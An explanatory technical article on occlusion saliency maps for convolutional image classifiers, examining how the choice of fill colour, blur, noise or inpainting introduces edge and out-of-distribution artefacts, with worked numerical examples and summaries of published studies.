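# Fill colours and out-of-distribution artefacts in occlusion saliency maps

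## What an occlusion map measures

An occlusion map is a heat map that shows how much covering each region of an image changes a model's score. It is used to find out which parts of an image the model depends on. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from December 2022, gives the example of a cat-or-dog classifier whose training photographs of cats all carried a watermark in the corner. The classifier did about as well as a sound one on an ordinary test set, but it nearly always labelled cats without the watermark as dogs. Covering the bottom left corner of a watermarked cat photograph with a black box was enough to change its prediction.

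The black box revealed the fault, but it is also part of the new picture. The model computes its score from the box's pixels just as it does from the cat's, so the change in score depends on both what the box hides and what the box looks like.

### Pixels, filters and scores

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers, one each for the red, green and blue channels. An image classifier is a program that turns those numbers into a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "Labrador" or "Persian cat". Training on a large collection of labelled photographs sets the program's internal weights.

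Most work on occlusion maps concerns convolutional networks, which are classifiers built from layers of filters. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over a small region of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products (a dot product), then slides the filter along and repeats the calculation. If a filter has positive weights on its left half and negative weights of equal size on its right half, the sum is zero over flat colour and large where a bright area on the left meets a dark one on the right. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and has 96 filters in its first layer, each 7 by 7 pixels. It sets negative sums to zero, and the filters of the next layer work on the results instead of on the pixels.

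A classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit, which can be of any size and either sign. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are two classes, with logits 4 and 1. The first class then has a probability of about 95%. If covering part of the image raises the second logit to 4, the first class's probability falls to 50%, even though its own logit has not changed. An occlusion map of probabilities can therefore show a large drop where the covering only raised another class's logit.

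Software usually normalises the image before any filter runs. PyTorch, a widely used library for building networks, subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. For ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, the usual red, green and blue means are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel that is zero in every channel after this step has the average colour of the collection, a slightly warm grey, rather than black. Black becomes roughly −2.1, −2.0 and −1.8.

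### The sliding patch

To make an occlusion map, one picks a patch, usually a square, and a fill, meaning the pixel values to put inside it. The model runs once on the untouched image. Then one paints the patch over the top left corner, runs the model again and notes the difference, moves the patch along by a fixed step (the stride), and carries on until the patches have covered the whole image. With *x* for the image and *f* for the score of the class in question:

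importance of patch *p* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *p* replaced by the fill)

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the same formula for a patch that covers a single input value and a fill of zero. The result is positive if the patch lowered the score and negative if it raised it. Where patches overlap, Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, gives each pixel the average difference across all the patches that covered it. A 45-pixel patch moving in steps of 9 pixels across a 224-pixel image has 21 positions in each direction, so one map needs 441 runs of the model.

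A small example shows how much an occlusion map depends on the fill colour. A greyscale image has four pixels, A, B, C and D, with brightness 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The model's score is 3A + B − C, so D has no effect. The original image scores 2.7 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 2.4. Blacking out A lowers the score to −0.3, so A's importance is the difference, 2.7. The same calculation gives the importance of each of the other pixels.

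| Pixel covered | Black fill (0) | Mid-grey fill (0.5) | White fill (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| C | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model and the image are the same in every column. With a black fill, A's importance of 2.7 is more than the whole score of 2.4 because C lowers the score. With a white fill, A slightly lowers the score and only C raises it. Each column correctly gives the effect of replacing a pixel with that shade, so it would be wrong to read it as how much the model uses the pixel without mentioning the shade.

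The sliding patch comes from a short passage in Zeiler and Fergus, who wanted to know whether a classifier identifies the object in a picture or just uses the surroundings. They moved a grey square across test images and plotted the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and with the ball still in view the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. They concluded that the model does locate objects. Their published examples make the idea convincing, but three photographs and one kind of fill are not enough to show that the grey square was harmless. In 2014, Zhou and others replaced the grey with random pixel values, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features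 in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016).

### Covering many regions at once

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) classify the sliding patch as one of 26 methods that simulate removing part of the input. The methods differ in how they remove it, which model output they measure and how they summarise the results as a map. Two of them, LIME and RISE, appear often in the literature on fills.

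Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME cuts the image into superpixels (small areas of similar colour), covers random sets of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which superpixels remain visible. Each superpixel's fitted weight is its importance. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, describe the standard software, which by default makes 1,000 altered images and covers each superpixel in each image with probability 1/2. They show that, if every altered image counts equally, a superpixel's weight tends to the average score with it visible minus the average score with it covered as the number of altered images grows. This is the occlusion formula averaged over random coverings of the other superpixels. LIME remains in use, for example in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026),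 which applies it to classifiers of document images.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) alters images with random grids instead of superpixels. It draws a coarse grid of random zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it, which leaves some areas unchanged and dims others, down to zero. A pixel's importance is the average score over the altered images in which that pixel stayed visible. The grid is enlarged smoothly partly to keep sharp edges out of the altered images. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) includes RISE in its survey of explanation methods for object detectors.

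LIME replaces each superpixel with probability one half, so a typical LIME image has about half its area replaced. A single 45×45 patch replaces 4% of a 224×224 image. Evidence about fills from heavily covered images therefore applies directly to LIME, but only with some caution to a sliding patch.

### What covering does to an image

It would be simpler to leave the pixels out. With text one can: delete a word and a shorter sentence remains. A convolutional filter, however, has to multiply each of its weights by some number at every position, and no number stands for "nothing here". Zero is a colour like any other. As Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, put it, these networks need an unbroken image and one cannot leave a "hole" in it. (Vision transformers, which take an image as a list of separate pieces, do allow pieces to be dropped.)

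Covering a region of an image removes its content, but it also adds a colour and an outline. The map is meant to show only the effect of removing the content.

In the toy model, the effects of content and fill colour can be separated exactly. A pixel's importance is weight × (brightness − fill), which equals the pixel's own contribution (weight × brightness) minus the fill's contribution (weight × fill). Black looks neutral in this example because its value is zero and the score is a plain sum. Jain and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails when a model contains additive constants or when the fill covers only part of the input, as it always does in an occlusion map.

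The toy example has no outline effect because its score treats each pixel separately. A real filter that straddles the patch's border takes in both fill and photograph, and Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, suspect that the abrupt change there activates edge-sensitive filters. They treat the mask's shape as a source of unwanted signal separate from its colour. Scattered black squares, for example, resemble a maze or a crossword. Petsiuk and colleagues mention the reverse case, in which an oval piece of photograph on a blank canvas may be classified as "balloon". In a network with many layers, the effects of content, colour and outline also interact, so subtraction cannot recover the content effect from a single map. The fill artefact is the part of a score change that comes from the fill or its border rather than from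 the loss of what was underneath.

Even if the fill erased each region perfectly, an occlusion map would measure only the effect of covering one region while the rest of the image stays in place. When Google PAIR used smaller boxes in the watermark example, the map no longer highlighted the corner, because covering one box at a time does not show the effect of covering several together. A low value can therefore mean that a region is redundant rather than that the model ignores it.

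A covered photograph may also be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs does not show how it will behave on photographs with a flat grey square in them. Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on both the image and the model's training. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that covering parts of an image affected ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, far less when its training had included greyed-out regions.

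Covering regions of an image can systematically shift a model's predictions, whatever those regions contained. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. In their example, they blacked out the most relevant parts of a flatworm photograph, the least relevant parts, or random ones, and each time an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 gave a wrong label, such as crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling. The photograph contained no crossword, and that label came from the black squares. In the Pomeranian example, by contrast, the new label was for a tennis ball that was in the picture, as one would expect if the grey square did little more than hide the dog's face.

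### What the software paints

Many users never choose a fill, because the software has a default.

The default fill value is zero in Captum and in Xplique, a library from DEEL-AI. MathWorks' *occlusionSensitivity* function for MATLAB uses the mean of the input data in each channel. MONAI, a medical imaging library, fades the image smoothly towards zero at the centre of the patch by default, but can instead use the mean of the patch, the mean of the image or a chosen value.

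| Tool | Fill if the user sets none | Patch if the user sets none |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | zero | none; the user must give a size |
| Xplique (DEEL-AI) | zero | 3 pixels |
| MATLAB (MathWorks) | mean of each channel | 20% of the input size |
| MONAI | soft fade to zero | 16 pixels |
| LIME, as Garreau and Mardaoui describe it | mean colour of each superpixel | one superpixel |

The colour that "zero" in this table produces depends on where the image is normalised. PyTorch's *Model Interpretability using Captum* (2020) normalises the image first and then covers it with zeros, which a comment in the code correctly describes as grey. If the normalisation is inside the model instead, the library receives raw pixels between 0 and 1, and the same setting paints black squares. The call to the library is identical in both cases, and no warning appears.

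"Mean" is also ambiguous. It can be the average colour of ImageNet, which Balasubramanian and Feizi use for greying out, or the average of the individual image or of the covered region. MONAI computes the image mean as a single number across all channels, so on a strongly tinted photograph its fill lacks the tint that a channel-by-channel mean would keep. Sign conventions also vary. MONAI returns the score with the patch in place rather than the difference from the original score, so low values mark the important regions. Anyone reproducing an occlusion map needs to know the fill value for each channel and whether the software applied it before or after normalisation.

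## What a painted patch does inside a convolutional network

A fill affects a network's score only through the filters that process it, and researchers know fairly well what the earliest filters respond to. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the first 1,056 units of that image classifier into families. They report that the first layer of every vision model they had looked at consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast filters. Gabor filters have alternating stripes of positive and negative weights and respond to edges at a particular angle, so the outline of a painted patch can excite them. Colour-contrast filters respond to a difference between colour channels, so the patch's colour can excite them.

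Sorting the units in later layers is partly a matter of judgement, and Olah and colleagues spent only a few minutes on many units. The first layer is easier to check because anyone can print its weights as small pictures. Colour also matters in later layers. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) found that colour-selective units made up 30% of the second layer and about 20% of deeper layers in a network called VGG-M. Turning the test photographs grey raised the network's error rate from 27.5% to 51.1%.

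### Black, magenta and grey in numbers

Suppose a first layer has two filters, each of which subtracts the value of one pixel from the value of the pixel to its right. A pixel's value is R + G + B for the brightness filter and R − 2G + B for the colour filter. The colour value is large for magenta, strongly negative for green and close to zero for any shade of grey. R, G and B are the channel values after normalisation with the ImageNet means given earlier and the usual standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. The patch lies on a background of exactly the average ImageNet colour, where all three normalised channels are zero.

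A black patch has channel values of about −2.12, −2.04 and −1.80. At the step from the ground into the patch, the brightness filter gives their sum, −6.0, and the colour filter gives −2.12 + 4.07 − 1.80 = 0.15. Pure magenta, with full red and blue and no green, has values of 2.25, −2.04 and 2.64. Its brightness response is 2.9, about half the size of black's, but its colour response is 9.0, about sixty times as large. An uncommon colour can therefore strongly activate filters that barely respond to black.

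| Patch and ground | Brightness step | Colour step |
|---|---|---|
| Black on average colour | −6.0 | 0.15 |
| Magenta on average colour | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| Mean grey on average colour | 0 | 0 |
| Mean grey on white snow | −7.3 | −0.03 |
| Black on white snow | −13.3 | 0.12 |
| Mean grey on grass (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Mean grey looks perfect in the third row only because the ground there happens to match it. Beside snow, it makes a bigger brightness step than black makes on average ground, and beside grass it activates the colour filter more strongly than black does in any row. The ground usually changes along the outline of a patch, so one patch can make a large step on one side and almost none on another. These comparisons carry over to a real network, but the exact values do not, because real filters span more pixels and have different weights.

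Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that a first-layer filter adds up red, green and blue in fixed proportions, so it responds to edges between certain colours, not to all edges. They trained a single filter to tell tiny images of randomly coloured diagonal edges from images of noise. After 1,000 rounds of training, it was right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. A small network with three such filters and a further layer reached 99.9%. Changing the fill colour in an occlusion map therefore affects both the strength of the artefact and which filters produce it.

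### The border, the interior and the rectifier

At the left border of the black patch, the photograph is on the left and the patch on the right, and the brightness filter gives −6.0. At the right border the order is reversed and the filter gives +6.0. The rectifier then sets negative values to zero, so only the right border remains in this channel. Magenta is brighter than the ground, so with a magenta patch the same filter responds at the left border instead. A picture of one channel may therefore show a bright line down one side of a patch and nothing on the other.

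Another channel usually responds to the border that this filter misses. Olah and colleagues report that Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other, and this filter's partner would respond to the left border of the black patch. They also found second-layer units that add the outputs of both filters and so respond to an edge whichever side is darker.

Inside the patch, an edge filter covers only flat colour, its positive and negative weights cancel, and it gives zero. A filter whose weights do not cancel gives the same non-zero result at every position in the interior:

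interior response = *W*<sub>R</sub>*r* + *W*<sub>G</sub>*g* + *W*<sub>B</sub>*b* + constant

Here *r*, *g* and *b* are the fill's normalised channel values, and each *W* is the sum of the filter's weights for that channel. A filter that computes R − 2G + B from one pixel alone would give 9.0 throughout a magenta patch and 0.15 throughout a black one. Interior responses grow with the patch's area and border responses with the length of its outline. Even so, a 7 by 7 filter that moves one pixel at a time has 1,080 positions that straddle the edge of a 45-pixel square, compared with 1,521 wholly inside it.

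In ResNet-50 and many other networks, batch normalisation comes between the filter and the rectifier. It subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. During training the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images, but in normal use they are fixed numbers saved from training. The network therefore doesn't adjust for a patch, and if magenta pushes a channel ten standard deviations above its usual level, the channel stays there. The older network of Zeiler and Fergus instead normalised each response against the other channels at the same position, so a strong border response could also weaken the responses of other filters nearby.

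Batch normalisation also shifts filter responses of zero to other values. If a channel has a mean of −0.5, a standard deviation of 1, a scale of 1 and a shift of 0.2, a filter response of 0 becomes 0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, which passes the rectifier. A mean-grey patch that excites no first-layer filter therefore still produces a flat, positive area in that channel, and the next layer processes it like any other input. The way brightness is encoded as numbers also affects other explanation methods. *Feature salience* (2026) found that feature attribution methods gave watermarks much less importance when small numbers represented bright pixels than when large numbers did.

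### How the patch spreads through later layers

Deeper in the network, the colour of the border matters less. Le and Kayal looked for the single unit in each layer of a trained VGG-16, a common convolutional network, that best separated edges of any colour from noise. The best unit's accuracy was about 56% in the first layer, 60 to 63% in the second, depending on the angle of the edge, and 87 to 98% in the third. These figures are upper limits, because Le and Kayal set each unit's threshold on the test data. Still, they suggest that by the third layer some units will respond to the outline of a patch in almost any contrasting colour.

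Matching the colour does not remove the outline either. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of units that respond where fine detail borders a smoother area. A flat patch on fur or grass creates such a border on every side, even if its colour is the exact average of its surroundings. In the fifth layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found boundary detectors that combine this cue with others and are mostly insensitive to the direction of the change.

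Olah and colleagues also found "black and white" detectors in the fourth layer, which respond to the absence of colour. Nearly all the large weights of such a detector are negative and connect it to colour units. A grey patch that leaves the colour units at zero would therefore remove the detector's usual inhibition. They did not test patches, but the weights imply that a fill can be neutral in the first layer and still excite a unit in the fourth.

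Each layer's filters combine neighbouring values from the layer before, so the effect of a border widens with depth. The best evidence for this comes from the edge of the image, where most convolutional networks add a rim of zeros to each layer's input so that filters have something to multiply there. This zero padding resembles a fill that surrounds every picture. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) fed an input of all zeros to a network that detects traffic lights. The average activation was flat after the first layer, but after the second it had a rim one pixel wide, darker on the left and brighter on the other three sides. The rim grew thicker in later layers, and lines began to move inward from about the eighth.

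Artefacts of this kind still occur. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) describes a group of units that responded strongly to every stimulus and attributes the group to padding at the edges of the network's maps. The group disappeared when only the central regions were sampled.

Padding is harsher than a painted patch in one respect, because the network inserts new zeros at every layer, whereas a patch enters only once, with the pixels. The patch's outline should therefore blur as it spreads. *Designing BERT for Convolutional Networks* (2023), which covers parts of images to train networks, notes that the pattern of zeroed patches vanishes after several convolutions. By then, values from the photograph and the fill have mixed. This makes the artefact harder to deal with, because no later layer has a clean record of which areas were covered and could be left out.

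### Activation pictures from ResNet-50

For each photograph, Zeiler and Fergus took the fifth-layer channel that responded most strongly to the uncovered image and plotted its total activation at each position of the grey square. The activation fell when the square hid the part of the image that had excited the channel, such as a dog's face. This is good evidence that hiding content has an effect. This method could hardly have revealed a fill artefact, because a channel that the square newly excites is unlikely to be the strongest one without the square.

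To examine the border, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered a square in the middle of a dog photograph and showed one slice of the activations after the first residual block of ResNet-50, a group of layers near the start of the network. They report that painting the square grey produced artefacts along its edge and non-zero values inside it. They then used layer masking, which carries the mask through the network so that the network does not process covered pixels, and set the covered area to zero at each layer. The interior was empty, but the top edge of the square showed up as a bright line. The line disappeared when they filled the cells next to the border with the average of their visible neighbours instead of zeros.

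The bright top edge fits their hypothesis about edge-sensitive filters well, since a rectified edge filter would fire on one side only. Lopsided filters could also cause it, because they can treat the top of a square differently from the bottom. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the average filters next to some layers of ResNets are lopsided when the training images measure 224 by 224 pixels, because at that size the layers that shrink the map effectively apply padding only at the top and left. One slice from one photograph is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The bright line that Balasubramanian and Feizi describe in most detail comes from the version with zeros at every layer, which ordinary occlusion maps do not use.

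Their accuracy figures are stronger evidence that the border matters. They covered more and more of each image and computed the area under the accuracy curve, which is higher when accuracy holds up better. Averaged over several ways of choosing what to cover, the scores were 0.440 for grey paint, 0.450 for layer masking with zeros and 0.560 for layer masking with neighbouring values. Keeping the covered pixels out of the network therefore helped very little by itself, and about nine tenths of the improvement over grey paint came from also changing the values beside the border.

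They also tried partial convolution, an image-repair technique that strengthens border responses by scaling up the filter's result wherever part of its window is covered. With random 16-pixel squares covered, accuracy was 0.192, against 0.240 for grey paint and 0.577 for layer masking with neighbouring values. Accuracy therefore fell when the border responses grew and rose when they shrank, as one would expect if those responses do harm.

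Neither comparison shows that edge filters are responsible, because changing the values at a border changes the output of every filter there. The curves also extend to images that are almost entirely covered, often by many small squares whose combined outline is long. A single sliding patch has a much shorter outline, so its border may have a correspondingly small effect.

### What would confirm the edge-filter hypothesis

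The most direct test would be to record the activation of every first-layer channel along the border, with and without the patch. If the hypothesis is right, the increase in activation should be concentrated in filters with edge-like weights, and it should move between channels when the fill changes from black to magenta, as in the arithmetic above. Softening the patch's outline while keeping its colour should also shrink both the activations and the change in score.

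A third possibility is to switch the edge filters off (ablation) and see whether the patch still changes the score. However, the network also uses those filters for ordinary photographs. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites a finding that removing orientation-selective filters from shallow layers harms classification more than removing unselective ones. A lower score on the patched image would therefore prove little. A better test would compare the drop in score that the patch causes with all filters on and with the edge filters off. It should repeat the comparison with the same number of randomly chosen filters switched off, and use several fills, since hiding the content also changes the score.

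As of late 2026, the hypothesis appears to be untested in this form. Recent work mostly tries to avoid or repair the problem. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) covers images with a soft Gaussian spot that blends into the local average brightness, to avoid sharp artificial edges. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not measure the effect of a hard edge. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) sorts existing repairs by whether they change the fill, the training or the architecture. Any of these repairs can work without anyone knowing which filters caused the problem. *On Pitfalls of Measuring Occlusion* (2022) tries to separate a network's edge bias from its robustness to occlusion, but it uses predictions rather than individual filters.

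The closest thing to a test concerns padding. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) compared each filter's activations along the edges of its map with those in the centre. In ResNet-50 they found 81 filters, 2% of those they examined, that respond distinctively to the zeros around the edge. For these filters only, they replaced the zeros with a mirrored copy of the adjacent values, without retraining the network. They did the same to 81 randomly chosen filters as a control.

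Changing the padding-aware filters shifted the average probability of every class, mostly by a few per cent. "Drum" lost 9% of its probability and "cheetah" gained 10%. Changing the random filters had little effect on most classes. Yet the predicted class changed in only 67 of the 5,000 validation images whose logits moved most.

This shows that a small set of filters can detect an artificial border and pass its effect on to the class scores. A patch in the middle of a photograph may not excite the same filters. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues warn that a row or column of zeros anywhere in the input would activate them, but did not test this. There is some reason to doubt it, because the study found none of these filters in the first layer, and those in later layers respond to zeros in their own input. After batch normalisation, a mean-grey patch is no longer zero in many channels, so the input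 those filters receive from it may be quite unlike padding.

A unit whose activation rises under a patch may be responding to the absence of what the patch hides rather than to the fill. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies units of this kind. Such a unit gets a negative connection from a detector for some feature and a positive input from elsewhere, so it is most active when the feature is missing. The paper's example is a classifier that recognises an Irish setter partly by the absence of a spaniel's snout. If a photograph contains both dogs and the patch hides the spaniel, the setter's score may go up. That rise is a real effect of hiding the spaniel and should not be attributed to the fill.

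If the rise comes from hiding the spaniel, it should persist, at least roughly, when the fill changes colour or the outline becomes softer, but if it comes from the border, it should change with both. We can't distinguish these two explanations using activation pictures made with a single fill.

### From activation to class score

A spurious activation changes an occlusion map only if its effect reaches the network's output. Pooling, which shrinks a feature map by combining neighbouring values, removes some of these activations. Zeiler and Fergus's network keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 area after the first layer. If the photograph already produces a response of 8 in one of these areas and the patch's border adds a response of 6, the pooled value is still 8. On a plain background, where the next largest response might be 1, the same border raises the pooled value to 6. The same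 patch can therefore have a larger effect over clear sky than over dense foliage.

The activation that remains changes a class's logit only if that class has a nonzero weight for the channel. ResNet-50 ends by averaging each channel over a 7 by 7 map, then computing each class's logit as a weighted sum of those averages. Suppose a patch raises one channel by 2 in seven of the 49 cells, which raises the channel's average by 0.29. If "Labrador" has a weight of 0.5 for this channel, its logit rises by 0.14. With a weight of zero, its logit doesn't change, however bright the activation looks in a picture. If "crossword puzzle" has a weight of 3, its logit rises by 0.86, and a map of Labrador's probability will show a drop that isn't caused by hiding the dog.

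The traffic-light detector shows the same dependence on weights in a real network. The lines from its padding raised the score for "background" and lowered the score for "traffic light" in a band near the top of the image. A clearly visible traffic light inside the band scored only 7%, but Alsallakh and colleagues could make it detectable again by shifting the image up or down. Padding with repeated adjacent values made the scores nearly even across the image.

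For painted patches, the wrong answers suggest which classes have such weights. When Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of the 16-pixel squares in each image, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. These classes plausibly draw on the units that the squares excite, but no one seems to have traced the path from filter to logit for them.

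Training can also change how much a network uses the border. Among the networks that Balasubramanian and Feizi compared, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 0.240 with random squares painted grey, and one whose training had included greyed-out regions had an accuracy of 0.723. With black squares the figures were 0.181 and 0.651, so most of the benefit carried over from grey to black. The squares were the same for both networks, and an edge filter with unchanged weights must give the same response to them, so either the early filters had changed or the later layers gave their responses less weight. The accuracy figures don't show which, and the second network's training recipe differed in other ways too. Comparing activation pictures from the two networks would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

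## Choosing the fill

An ideal fill would remove everything the network could use from the covered region and add nothing new. None of the fills in use does both. A flat colour adds an outline, blur leaves part of the content readable, and a generated fill can recreate the object the patch should hide.

The choice of fill has a large effect on the results of occlusion tests. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) covered random parts of photographs and measured how much of its confidence in its original answer a network kept. On a score from 0 to 1, the variation due to the fill was 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of pieces each photograph was divided into, 0.055 for the choice of network and 0.037 for the shape of the pieces.

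### Flat colours

Black is the easiest fill to produce but usually a poor one for photographs. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested eight networks on images with random 16-pixel squares covered, and accuracy held up better with ImageNet's mean grey than with black in every network. The difference in area under the accuracy curve was small for SqueezeNet (0.154 with grey, 0.117 with black) and much larger for EfficientNet (0.661 with grey, 0.252 with black). EfficientNet had been trained on images with greyed-out regions, as had the ResNet-50 whose tolerance of grey mostly carried over to black. EfficientNet's tolerance evidently didn't carry over, so a network that copes with one flat colour may still fail with another.

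Black works better as a fill where it is the normal background. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, drawn in white on black. They ranked the pixels by importance and replaced some of them with the image's minimum, its maximum or the dataset's mean. The minimum and the mean gave roughly similar results, but the maximum reversed the pattern. When they replaced 90% of the pixels, starting with the least important, a "1" was still classified as a "1" with the mean fill but as a "0" with the white fill. Both images kept the same white pixels in the middle, but the white fill had erased the edge between the stroke and its background. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that keeping such edges matters most.

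In the most extreme test, which kept only two of the 784 pixels, accuracy was 99.5% when the mean was the fill and 78.7% when the minimum was, although both fills are dark. Replacing scattered pixels in a tiny image is very different from sliding a square across a photograph, but the result suggests that two dark fills may not be interchangeable.

The channel mean is the usual alternative to black. It keeps the colour step small on average, though it can still stand out sharply on snow or grass. The channel median is similar, but a few very bright or dark pixels hardly affect it. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, used the median of each channel over the training set to cover parts of bird photographs. They say this reduces the out-of-distribution artefacts of filling with zeros, which is plausible,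 but they don't report a comparison with other fills. On normalised images zero is already the mean, so the median may differ from it only slightly.

Grey also fails when the hidden object is grey. Obelisks are generally grey and sunglasses are often black, and Balasubramanian and Feizi found that ResNet-50 often still classified images of these objects correctly after they had painted over the object. A grey obelisk-shaped area against a blue sky still looks like an obelisk. The occlusion map would then give the obelisk little importance, although the network may depend on it entirely.

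Another option is to run the network with several random fill colours and average the results, so that the map doesn't depend on a single draw. In the four-pixel example, however, this gives the same result as a single mid-grey. Pixel A's importance is 3 × (0.9 − fill), so random greys averaging 0.5 give 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, as mid-grey does. The average can differ from the result for the average colour only if the network is not simply a weighted sum of its inputs.

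It makes sense to draw the fill colours from the photograph, as Blücher and colleagues did for one of their fills. This avoids, for example, putting a magenta square in a picture of a forest. The spread of a region's importance scores across colours is worth keeping as well as the average, because a region has no settled importance if its score changes sign from one colour to the next. Jain and colleagues compared LIME maps across eight colours for a similar purpose.

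### Noise, blur and local averages

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) tested how well different fills remove an object. They used a segmentation network to outline the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, filled each outline in four ways, and counted how often Inception-v3, a convolutional classifier, still named the species correctly.

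| Fill over the bird | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

With a thousand classes, guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time. Some of the accuracy above that comes from the background rather than a leak through the fill, because a lake or a branch is legitimate evidence about which bird is likely. The bird's outline also remains visible under blur, grey and noise. But the background was the same for every fill, so the higher accuracy with blur than with grey must come from the fill, probably because a blurred bird keeps its colours and rough markings.

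Blurring a region can leave much of its information intact. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 photographs in full, with a radius of 10 pixels, and a ResNet-50 still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. A map made with that blur therefore understates the importance of anything the network can recognise from coarse colour and shape. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that a network can rely heavily on a region and still be insensitive to slight corruption of it. A stronger blur removes more information, but a very strong one turns the region into a nearly flat patch of its average colour.

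Noise gives the best result in the table if the aim is to make the bird unrecognisable. However, its score is lower than that of inpainting, which replaces the bird with plausible background. Either the inpainted pictures contained traces of the bird, or the noise damaged the network's use of the genuine clues around it. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Noise certainly adds fine, high-contrast detail that few photographs contain.

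A local average fills the patch with the colour of its surroundings, which reduces the colour step at the border and uses no information from the hidden pixels. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, computed it from the visible pixels in a 15 by 15 window. A window that size in the middle of a 45-pixel patch would contain no visible pixels, so a large patch needs a wider window or a method that works inwards from the border. The fill is still smooth, and it takes on the object's colour when the patch lies wholly inside a large object. For example, a patch in the middle of a black dog is filled with black.

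### Borrowed and shuffled pixels

A patch from another photograph has natural colours and textures, but it may also contain distracting content, such as half a face or a wheel. Blücher and colleagues found that filling regions from random training images made a network's confidence in its original answer fall steeply. They attribute this to the contradiction between the borrowed pixels and the rest of the scene, since the pixels themselves are ordinary. Averaging over many donor images reduces the influence of any one of them, but the computation required grows in proportion to their number.

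Shuffling a region's pixels at random removes shapes and edges but keeps every colour value, so the resulting map measures only the importance of the pixels' arrangement. If a network recognises a lemon by its yellow, shuffling the lemon may barely change the network's output, and the map will make the lemon look irrelevant. Shuffling has almost no effect on smooth sky, but it turns a region with strong contrasts into a speckled square that resembles noise.

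### Generative inpainting

An inpainter is a generative model that invents pixels to fit the visible part of an image. It makes it possible to define importance without naming any particular colour:

importance of patch *p* = *f*(*x*) − average of *f*(*x* with *p* replaced by plausible content)

The average is taken over everything that might have been behind the patch, given the rest of the picture. Chang and colleagues present this average as the principled definition of not seeing a region and approximate it with samples from a generative model.

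Chang and colleagues compared six fills on a ResNet: the channel mean, blur, random colour, the local average and two trained inpainters. They searched for the smallest region that would keep the network's answer when everything else was replaced, rather than sliding a patch across the image. The mean, blur and random fills tended to produce maps with more scattered specks. They suspect that these fills "may fool edge filters", which is consistent with the edge-filter hypothesis but doesn't test it. To measure the specks, they calculated how much of each map lay outside the box that annotators had drawn around the object, over 1,971 images. The stronger inpainter did best. This measure treats the background as irrelevant by definition, so it would also penalise a map that correctly showed a network relying on the background.

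An example from Agarwal and Nguyen shows both the benefit and the danger of inpainting. A classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832. A 29-pixel grey patch over part of the car reduced this to 0.391. When LIME greyed out much of the background but left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.003. It seems unlikely that the background mattered so much more than the car. Inpainting the same regions produced natural-looking pictures and often smaller drops. But where the patch had hidden part of the car, the inpainter drew the missing part back in.

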